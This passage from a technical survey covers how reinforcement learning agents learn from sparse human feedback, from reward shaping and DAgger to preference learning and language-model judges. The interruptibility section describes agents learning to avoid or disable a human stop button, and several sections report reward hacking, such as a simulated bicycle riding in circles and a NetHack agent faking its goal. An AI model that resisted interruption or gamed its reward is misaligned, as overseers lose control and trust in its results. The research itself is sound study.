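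An agent can therefore explore without supervision before anyone specifies the goal, but it still needs a reward value for every state and action afterwards. With 100 states and four actions, that is 400 values, even if the reward doesn't depend on the time step. A program can supply them instantly, but a person would have to rate 400 cases or train a reward model that generalises from fewer. Jin and colleagues regard learning the reward as the easy part, because an agent that has explored the whole environment has also observed the rewards throughout it. This is reasonable when the environment provides the rewards, but their bound counts episodes and leaves out human judgements.

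Relying on a table of states also fails in practice. Matusch and colleagues shrank images to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, and even these allow $4^{64}$ combinations, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Later work replaced the table with a more compact description. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) cites a bound of about $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$, which does not depend on the number of states, for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ features. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) keeps the same two phases but allows nonlinear descriptions. Someone still has to find a description that fits the environment, which is hard for camera images of a cluttered tabletop.

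The proof by Jin and colleagues also assumes that the agent starts afresh after every episode. A real robot that tries to visit every state it can reach will eventually break the plug, and it can't then start afresh unless someone replaces the plug.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent that knows its goal may still need frequent signals on the way there, and the obvious approach is to give it a bonus for each step in the right direction. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

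The circling was a correct solution to the problem they had set. Suppose the goal pays 1 and ends the attempt, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the agent can follow a loop that pays a bonus of 0.1 at every step. Circling forever is worth

$$0.1 + 0.1\gamma + 0.1\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.95} = 2$$

which is twice as much as the goal, even if the goal is only one step away. A better learning algorithm would only find the loop sooner.

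Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. The progress reward that Nie and colleagues gave their plug robot is one example. In general, the designer assigns every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, typically higher nearer the goal, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential on top of its ordinary reward:

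$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because the potentials in between cancel, as they did for the plug robot. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left if the final state has a potential of zero, or if the task never ends and $\Phi$ is bounded, since the other term then shrinks to nothing. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount.

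The loop now gives no net reward. Let $\Phi$ be 0 at one place and 1 at another. Riding from the first to the second gives a reward of 0.95, and riding back gives −1, which is −0.95 after one step of discounting.

Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* presents the proof using Q-values. Shaping changes $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the same. The identity holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original task.

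Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change of a different form, other than rescaling the reward by a positive factor, can make a bad policy look optimal in some environment. A designer who uses an ordinary bonus therefore needs to know something about the environment to be sure the bonus is harmless.

A bonus of this form can give frequent feedback, but it cannot specify the goal. If a designer removed the task reward and kept only the bonus, all policies would be equally good, including standing still.

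A potential still has to be chosen. The optimal value function is ideal and would make learning easy, but knowing it requires having already solved the task. In one example Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid and each move succeeds with a probability of 0.8, so a designer who knows where the goal is can set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

A misleading potential does not change which policy is best, but it can make that policy much harder to find. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning with a table of values, shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial estimates. The potential is a first guess that experience corrects. If the guess is too low, the time to reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

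The cancellation also breaks easily in practice. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that in episodes of finite length every terminal state must have zero potential. Otherwise the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and the agent is rewarded for ending an episode near the goal without reaching it. The guarantee can hold even if the designer changes the potential during training, provided that the potential used for each state is the same when the agent arrives as when it leaves. But many agents reuse stored experience, so they may combine rewards from an old potential with rewards from a new one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists stored experience, learned critics and reward rescaling among the parts of modern systems that put the guarantee in doubt.

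The original theorem does not cover curiosity rewards, because they depend on what the agent has already seen as well as on its current state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that almost all intrinsic rewards depend on history in this way and that they can change which policy is optimal. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, therefore define the potential over the agent's whole history. One of their example potentials is the number of different states visited so far. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten states visited, reaching an eleventh adds $0.99 \times 11 - 10 = 0.89$ to the reward, and a step that reaches no new state subtracts 0.1.

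Lidayan and colleagues proved that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, no policy can end up maximising the combined reward by giving up some of the real reward. The potential must eventually level off, after which the bonus is the same whatever the agent does. A noisy television could therefore supply only a limited total bonus. But the theorem covers only the policy the agent finally settles on, and the agent may still waste a lot of training time on the television before then.

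### Giving an agent a reward other than the objective

Shaping theory protects the optimal policy, which many agents are too limited to find. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward makes a given agent do best by its designer's standard. They call that standard the fitness $F$, and the optimal reward is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[F(h)\right]$$

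where $E$ is an environment drawn from those the agent might face, and $h$ is the agent's life in that environment when it learns from reward $r$. The fitness is itself one of the candidate rewards, so $r^*$ can never do worse than using the objective directly. That much follows from the definition. Whether another reward does better depends on the agent, and here the evidence is experimental.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and it couldn't remember where it had looked. Its designers wanted it to eat as many worms as possible.

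| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions it has not taken recently | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

Rewarding the bird for exactly what its designers wanted led it to eat about one worm in 116,000 steps, far worse than moving randomly. The best reward gave avoiding recent actions a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. The bonus for avoiding recent actions led the bird to search systematically, which made up for some of its missing memory.

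In another experiment the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The added reward helped at intermediate planning depths. At a depth of eight steps, enough to find food from any square, the reward no longer made a difference. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a reward that differs from the objective. If they are right, such rewards should matter less as agents improve.

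The designer still has to state the objective. Singh and colleagues compared 54,000 reward functions for an agent that had to open boxes to get food. In one version of the task, the best reward function also rewarded the agent for opening boxes, which looks like a preference for play. Some reward functions led the agent to keep boxes open even more often, but then it spent too little time eating. The researchers could reject those functions only because they counted the food eaten under each one. A simulator makes this easy, but if a person had to judge the results, the search could take more labour than it saved.

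Reusing a reward spreads the work of optimising it over more than one world. Sorg and colleagues optimised a reward for a world with a dark room, and an agent using it in a world with a strong fan ate 0.078 worms per step. In the fan world, an agent ate 0.081 per step with a reward optimised there and 0.034 with the plain objective of eating worms, which was the same in both worlds.

### Why corrections can work better than demonstrations

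A person who would rather not write any reward can show the agent what to do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why copying demonstrations becomes unreliable in long tasks. Suppose the agent picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert encountered, and each step can cost at most 1. Sooner or later it makes a mistake and enters a situation the expert never got into. It has no examples to follow there, so it may go wrong at every remaining step. There are $T$ steps at which the trouble can start, each with a chance of about $\epsilon$, and it can then cost up to $T$. The extra cost can therefore reach

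$$T \times \epsilon \times T = T^2\epsilon$$

and there are tasks in which it really does grow this way.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The agent first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then acts for itself, and the expert writes down the correct action for each state it reaches. The agent adds these labels to the earlier data, trains again on everything, and repeats the process. Its examples now include the situations that follow from its own mistakes. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most

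$$uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy on all the states collected, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with the task. The number $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The plug robot makes 200 movements per attempt. If both error rates are 0.1%, copying can lead to up to 40 extra mistakes. If the expert can recover from any error with a loss of at most five steps, $u$ is 5 and DAgger's bound is 1, plus the constant. Doubling the length of an attempt raises these figures to 160 and 2.

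The improvement depends on $u$ staying small. If one bad push bends a pin so that no expert can finish the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. The proof also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for neural networks. The error rate may not stay at 0.1% either, since the agent now has to learn the right action in many odd positions as well as the normal ones. The number of rounds also grows roughly with $uT$, which is 1,000 in this example.

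DAgger needs as many labels from the expert as per-step scoring does, and each label has to name the right action instead of just grading one. The theorem therefore supports collecting human input in the situations the agent gets itself into, but it doesn't show that less input is enough. In HIL-SERL, a later method for training robots, an operator provides input from those situations by taking over only when something goes wrong. But the operator labels only a fraction of the states, and DAgger's guarantee assumes a label for all of them.

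DAgger lets the expert steer for part of the time while the agent collects data, as long as this share falls towards zero over the rounds. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest schedule, in which the expert steers only in the first round, often worked best. This favours infrequent control, but the expert still had to label the collected states afterwards.

### How interruptions can distort learning

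When a person takes over from an agent, the agent's rewards also change. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The designer still wants the outdoor work done first, but the average reward for that work is now only 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong worry more that an agent could learn to disable the button that stops it.

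An agent is safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it comes to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Suppose an agent with discount factor $\gamma = 0.5$ can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, or take a route that gives 1 per step and passes through a second state. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If a person blocks the agent in the second state at least half the time, so that it gets 0 for that step, the route is worth less than 1.75. An agent that includes the interruptions in its value estimates is not safely interruptible here, because it will stay where it is even though the route would be better without interruptions.

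Whether an agent counts them depends on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both adjust the estimate for an action towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available in the next state, even if the agent doesn't get to take it, while Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken. When a person forces a poor action, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the earlier decision to go there, and the agent learns to prefer staying. Q-learning's estimate for the route still approaches 2. Orseau and Armstrong also made Sarsa safely interruptible by replacing the forced action in the update with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

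This works only if the interruption replaces the agent's action and does not change the environment. A joystick takeover meets this condition if the robot records the operator's movements as the actions taken. Carrying the robot indoors does not, because it changes the result of going outside, and Q-learning would learn that change.

The proof also assumes a correct reward function, a finite number of states, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. To allow that much exploration, interruptions must sometimes fail, though the probability of failure shrinks over time. An operator who interrupts an agent to keep it from going over a cliff would not accept that condition. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly and include the usual algorithms for training language models.

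Safe interruptibility also conflicts with using interventions as feedback. Q-learning can learn from an operator's movements, because it doesn't matter who chose an action, but it doesn't use the fact that the operator saw a need to step in. A designer could use that fact by penalizing every takeover, and RLIF, another method for robots, treats the intervention itself as a reward signal. Both give the agent an incentive to avoid interventions, either by behaving in ways that people leave alone or by preventing them from intervening.

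## Experiments that count human judgements

In the drawer example, one word from a person was enough to specify the goal. Most tasks take more, and experiments in which researchers counted the judgements they collected give some idea of how much more. These experiments also show where the feedback comes from once the person has stopped.

### Scoring actions as they happen

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a system for per-step feedback called TAMER. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it has just done and another to disapprove. From these presses the agent learns $\hat H(s,a)$, an estimate of the feedback it would get for action $a$ in state $s$, and it picks the action with the highest estimate:

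$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

This formula omits later rewards because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences. Under that assumption, disapproval of a badly placed Tetris piece reflects the problems it will cause ten moves later. The trainer therefore does most of the credit assignment that the agent would otherwise have to do.

The delay before a person reacts remains. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and it chooses an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press referred to some moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with all moments equally likely. An action that falls entirely within this window gets 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

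Nine people trained Tetris agents. The instructions in Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) allow about 15 minutes for the recorded session, plus practice. By the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average, while Sarsa, learning from the game's own reward, reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The agents kept playing using $\hat H$, their learned model of the trainer's feedback.

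Programs that searched for a policy using only the score did far better in the end than agents trained by people. One cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. In Mountain Car, where 19 people trained agents, Sarsa caught up after about five attempts. Human feedback gave agents a fast start, but where an automatic score existed, programs that trained for longer without people could match or beat them.

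Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to agents that see only the screen. With 15 minutes of feedback, people trained agents to play Atari Bowling, often better than the trainers could. Deep reinforcement learning systems of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training. The agents needed less human feedback partly because they trained on each piece of it repeatedly, and because part of the network had already learned to compress and reconstruct screens from random play.

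### When the same action earns praise and blame

TAMER assumes that a trainer's opinion of an action does not depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people online to train a virtual dog to cross a grid quickly without stepping on green cells. In the third attempt every dog took the same safe detour, and the researchers compared the feedback, given on a scale from −50 to 50, for the first step of that detour.

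People who had seen their dog walk through the green cells gave that step 9.8 on average. Those whose dog had always taken the detour gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had taken the shortest safe route gave it −10.8. The first group praised an improvement, the second punished a failure to improve, and the third punished a dog that had got worse.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as the advantage, which compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour:

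$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected return if the agent carries on as usual. Suppose the shortest safe route is worth 10, the detour 7 and the green cells 2. The detour then has an advantage of 5 for a dog that normally walks through the green cells, and −3 for a dog that normally takes the shortest route. The formula fits people's judgements only loosely, since it gives 0 for a dog that always takes the detour, and people were harshest with that dog.

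The COACH algorithm uses the trainer's feedback where an ordinary actor-critic algorithm would use the critic's estimate of the advantage. If the trainer gives no feedback, the policy doesn't change. The trainer can also gradually give less feedback without harming the policy, because the advantage of a good action shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it. In TAMER, by contrast, a single mild reward after many strong ones can lower the estimated reward for a good action enough to make the agent abandon it.

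One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned three of them. The robot made about 30 decisions a second, or some 3,600 in two minutes, so the trainer could not have judged each one separately. Each button press adjusted a run of recent decisions. The effect of an ordinary press halved for about every half-second further back a decision had been made. The effect of the strongest reward was still at 70% for decisions made two minutes earlier, so it reached back over the whole session. Even feedback given in real time is therefore much sparser than one judgement per step.

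### A model of the rater

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced each human rater with a separate network after ten minutes. Fifty people with no training in the method each rated an agent by moving a mouse over a scale, which produced a number at every step. The system added this number to the game's own reward. Meanwhile, the network learned to predict the person's rating from the situation and the action, and it supplied the ratings for the next ten minutes.

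In two maze games, the agents' success rates were up to 30% higher than those of the same algorithm with the game reward alone. The difference was small in a simple bowling game. After two minutes, guided agents were already exploring one of the mazes faster than unguided ones, but the unguided agents later caught up. The game reward (+10 for finding the treasure and −1 for each step) specified the goal throughout. People helped the agents explore and told them how they were doing.

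The simulated rater's contribution is harder to judge, because Zhang and colleagues report no run in which the agent continued on the game reward alone after the person left. They did find the rater's scores sensible on attempts it had not seen. Adding raw ratings to a reward also lacks the guarantee that a potential gives. MacGlashan and colleagues note that agents which treat human feedback as reward often find loops that keep earning praise, much like the bicycle that rode in circles.

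### Learning a reward from comparisons

Scoring in real time requires a person to watch the agent for as long as it trains, which is impractical for agents that need hundreds of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked in which clip better things happened. People could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't tell.

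A reward model $\hat r$ assigns a number to each observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. Its total for clip $i$ is $R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^i, a_t^i)$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same idea as chess ratings. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training minimises $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the person's choice. That loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a surprising answer changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the prediction to 71%.

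Each answer concerns a whole clip, but the model has to fit it using a sum of rewards for individual steps. If people keep preferring clips in which the robot is upright, the easiest way to fit their answers is to assign a higher reward to every step it spends upright.

Three processes run in parallel. The agent acts and learns from the predicted reward, the system selects pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, and the reward model trains on the answers so far. To choose the pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions differed most. This was a crude way to look for informative pairs, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

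"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports experiments that used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so an experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the agent's training.

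On the robot tasks, this was nearly as good as training on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed. In Q\*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback outperformed the same type of agent trained on the score. Random exploration rarely leads to overtaking, but the raters favoured any progress towards passing a car. The human-feedback results come from one run per task, so small differences between tasks mean little.

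The researchers chose the goal. For example, they told raters of a one-legged robot to prefer the clip in which its centre moved to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. The method converted the raters' comparisons into a reward for every step. It also worked for goals with no existing reward, such as teaching the same robot to do repeated backflips, which took about 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

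### Why the questions had to continue

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, and agents trained to maximise the predicted reward behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they played endless rallies. Curiosity-driven agents also played long rallies in Pong, but for a different reason.

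Early clips show a clumsy agent, so the answers to them say little about the situations a skilled agent gets into, which is the problem that DAgger addresses for demonstrations. But the rate could fall over time. In Atari, people answered 500 questions about an untrained agent, and the rate afterwards was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames so far. After five million frames, people were answering half as many questions per frame as at the beginning, and after 45 million a tenth as many.

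On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues would have needed many more comparisons of single frames than of clips to get the same result. People took a while to understand what a very short clip showed, so judging a longer one took little extra time. This counts against treating per-step feedback as the ideal that methods needing less human effort approximate, because a person with a second or two of context can give a more useful answer than one who grades an isolated movement.

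### Exploring before asking

At the start of training, an agent moves almost at random, so a person comparing two clips of its behaviour has little basis for preferring either. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) kept the 25-step clips and the Bradley-Terry model and addressed this problem by adding demonstrations, which also take human effort. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used an intrinsic reward instead, and is the most direct test of combining intrinsic motivation with sparse human feedback.

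Their agent first explores on an entropy reward,

$$r = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the states the agent has stored. The reward is high when the current state is far from anything familiar. The exploration phase lasts only 10,000 steps, or about ten attempts at a locomotion task. After that the agent drops the intrinsic reward, and a teacher starts comparing clips.

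Second, PEBBLE relabels the agent's stored experience. It recalculates all the stored rewards after every update to the reward model, because the update makes them out of date. A new answer from the teacher therefore also improves what the agent learns from its old experience, including what it collected while exploring.

On three simulated locomotion tasks, 1,400 comparisons were enough to match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its own version trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. Six tasks with a simulated robot arm took more comparisons: 2,500 to 10,000 for the easier ones, such as closing a drawer, and 25,000 to 50,000 for opening a drawer or sweeping an object into place.

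A program, not a person, made those comparisons by looking up the true reward, so fatigue and mistakes did not affect the answers. At four seconds each, 1,400 comparisons would take a person about an hour and a half, and 50,000 would take 56 hours. For some tasks, then, the feedback was sparse relative to the agent's experience but still more than most people would be willing to give.

Lee and colleagues tested the components separately on a walking task for a four-legged robot, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per version. Relabelling alone produced a large improvement. Adding the exploration phase further sped up learning and raised final performance. Adding the same phase to the older method helped on the four-legged robot and on a two-legged walker, but they report no gain on the third task, a running cheetah. The intrinsic reward was useful, but reusing experience contributed at least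 as much to the gain in efficiency.

Lee and colleagues also answered questions themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200 comparisons and the one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for their backflips, but neither experiment was a controlled trial. The standard hand-written reward had also produced a walker that got top scores while using only one leg. 200 human comparisons led it to use both, a correction the intrinsic reward could not have made.

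### Human hints that steer only the exploration

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, reversed this division of labour. In their method, HuGE, the goal is a given state, such as an object in its target position, and people help the agent find a way there. A person sees two states the agent has reached and says which is closer to the goal. From the answers a network learns a rough distance $f$, and the agent picks an earlier state $b$ to return to with probability

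$$p(b) \propto e^{-\alpha f(b)}$$

It then explores at random from there. If $\alpha$ is 1 and two states have estimated distances of 1 and 3, the agent picks the nearer one 88% of the time. Picking the farther one the other 12% of the time protects it against mistaken hints.

The policy learns by hindsight relabelling and never trains on the human answers. Hindsight relabelling treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. An attempt that ends with the object in the wrong place is still a correct example of how to move it to that place. With enough such examples, the policy learns to reach many states, eventually including the one people want. Wrong answers can slow the agent down, but they cannot change what it is trying to reach. In simulation, Torne and colleagues added a lot of noise to the answers, and the agent took longer but still succeeded.

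For an experiment in a simulated kitchen, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers. The recommended batch of 30 took less than two minutes, so at that rate the full set took under three hours. Agents trained on these answers did better than those trained on answers from a program, probably because people considered more than the simple distance measure the program used.

Torne and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on a mobile base. It needed around 130 answers over 20 hours to learn to pick up and place an object, and 150 over six hours to learn to draw. At four seconds each, 130 answers take under nine minutes, but that excludes five demonstrations at the start and the work of resetting the scene between attempts. Asking less often reduced the number of answers needed but increased the number of steps of experience, and on a real robot the added steps may outweigh the saved answers.

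### Grading the steps of an argument

Language models that write out their solutions have made per-step feedback a practical question again, because a person can mark each line right or wrong. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared such marks with feedback on the final answer alone, using school mathematics problems. Both kinds of feedback gave similar rates of correct answers, and checking only the answers took far less labelling. But faulty reasoning can lead to a correct answer. To get sound steps, they needed either step labels or a reward model whose scores resembled step labels. Their best system reduced the share of correctly answered solutions that contained an error from 14.0% to 3.4%.

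A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found step labels more useful. They had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style problems, or nearly eleven steps per solution. For each test problem, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

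The results conflict less than they seem to. Lightman and colleagues had a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. They also used the reward model to choose among finished solutions and did not train the model that wrote them by reinforcement learning. Their data show that step labels help to recognise a good solution, but not whether a model needs such labels to learn to write one.

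In late 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues introduced Math-Shepherd, which scores the steps of a solution without human judgements. It has a language model finish a partial solution several times. The latest step's score is the share of these completions that reach the known answer, which makes it a form of value function. If six of eight completions succeed after step three and only one of eight after step four, the scores are 0.75 and 0.125, and step four is probably a mistake.

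Such a score measures whether a step helps this particular model reach the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct, because a model can recover from an error or fail after a valid but difficult step. In early 2025, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team found that reward models trained on such scores were worse at finding errors than models trained on labels from people or a strong language model.

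By then, many developers had stopped using step scores for training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, published in January 2025, learned from automatic checks on the final answer and the format of its output. Its success rate on a 2024 competition for American school pupils rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had tried models that score steps but reported several problems with them, including that steps are hard to define and that the agent learns to exploit the scorer. Checking answers takes little human work because the same known answer can be used to grade any number of attempts. People still had to write the problems and answers, but that work does not grow with the length of training.

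When a program can check every line, the choice between feedback on steps and feedback on outcomes largely disappears. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned by writing proofs in the formal language Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows. A person or another model must check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but nobody has to read the proof to train the agent.

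This work still uses step rewards, but humans now rarely label the steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists detailed human feedback among the signals that are expensive and scarce, and describes several methods that compute step rewards from the model's own output. One of them, CoVo, uses the observation that correct lines of reasoning tend to converge on the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. Another, L2T, penalises steps that use many words and add little information. Both use intrinsic rewards by the test applied to curiosity. A third method, PROF, keeps only solutions whose step scores agree with the outcome check, so the outcome check can overrule the step scores.

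### A language model as the judge

Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have an answer key. For the rest, developers increasingly have a language model make the comparisons that people used to make, and Yu and colleagues list several large sets of these machine-made preferences. In 2023, Martin Klissarov, Mikael Henaff and colleagues applied the idea to exploration with Motif, an agent for NetHack, a dungeon game so large and deadly that agents rarely find its rewards by chance.

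NetHack describes events in short messages, such as the discovery of a hidden passage. Motif showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which was the better sign of progress. A reward model then learned from the answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, as it would from human comparisons. A separate agent played the game and received the predicted reward for each message, reduced if the same message had already appeared often in that attempt.

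Agents trained on this reward alone got higher scores than agents trained directly on the score. Changing a few words in Motif's prompt produced agents that collected gold, went down the stairs or fought monsters. But when the task was to find a character called the Oracle, one agent instead learned to make its own character hallucinate until another monster looked like the Oracle.

Motif needed a large collection of recorded play before training could start. Its successor ONI, which Qinqing Zheng, Henaff and colleagues published in 2025, removed this requirement. A language model labels messages while the agent plays, and the reward updates as the agent reaches new parts of the game. In the simplest version, the language model labels each new message as helpful or not, and a table stores the label for reuse if the message appears again. ONI performed about as well as Motif on hard NetHack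 tasks.

Both groups call this reward intrinsic because it does not come from the game. In this report's terms it is a reward model with a machine as its judge, because it depends on an outside opinion about what counts as progress. Reversing the game's score would not change a curious agent's behaviour, whereas a developer could reverse what Motif rewards by editing the prompt.

Motif still depends on human judgement. Llama 2 could identify a hidden passage as good for the player because people have written a great deal about games, including NetHack. Meta had also collected more than a million human comparisons of the model's answers for the chat version that Motif used. Motif therefore relied on those judgements in a game that the raters had probably never considered. This saves human effort, since one language model can judge many tasks without new raters. But the language model's errors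 carry over to the agent, and people are less likely to notice them when nobody is comparing clips.

### What took over from the rater

| Method | What people supplied | What gave feedback afterwards | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER (Knox and Stone) | About 15 minutes of key presses | Model of the trainer | Trainer |
| COACH (MacGlashan and colleagues) | Under 2 minutes per behaviour | Nothing; the policy stayed as it was | Trainer |
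| GUIDE (Zhang and colleagues) | 10 minutes of ratings | Model of the rater and the game reward | Game reward |
| Preference comparisons (Christiano and colleagues) | 700 to 5,500 comparisons | Reward model | Instructions to raters |
| PEBBLE (Lee and colleagues) | 50 to 200 comparisons; a program gave the rest | Reward model | Comparisons |
| HuGE (Torne and colleagues) | 130 to 2,678 hints | Hindsight relabelling | Given target state |
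| Answer checks | Problems with known answers | Automatic check | Known answers |
| Motif and ONI | A prompt | Reward from a language model's judgements | Prompt and language model |

In five of these eight cases, a learned model of human judgement accounted for most of the saving in human labour. Automatic checks saved the most labour overall, but only for tasks in which a program can recognise success. PEBBLE is the only case in which an intrinsic drive made a measured difference to the value of human feedback, and it did so in the first ten or so attempts, by giving the teacher behaviour worth comparing.

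## Robot experiments with occasional human takeover

A person who compares two clips of a robot trying to insert a plug can tell it which attempt was better. But if the plug keeps catching on the rim of the socket, neither attempt contains the movement that would free it. A person who takes the controls can supply that movement. This help matters more on real robots than in simulators because experience is scarcer. At ten movements a second, a robot takes 36,000 steps in an hour of practice, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent for 50 million steps.

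Most recent work of this kind builds on HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning). In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to train robot arms on tasks including installing memory cards, assembling an IKEA shelf, fitting a timing belt over pulleys and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower.

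### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

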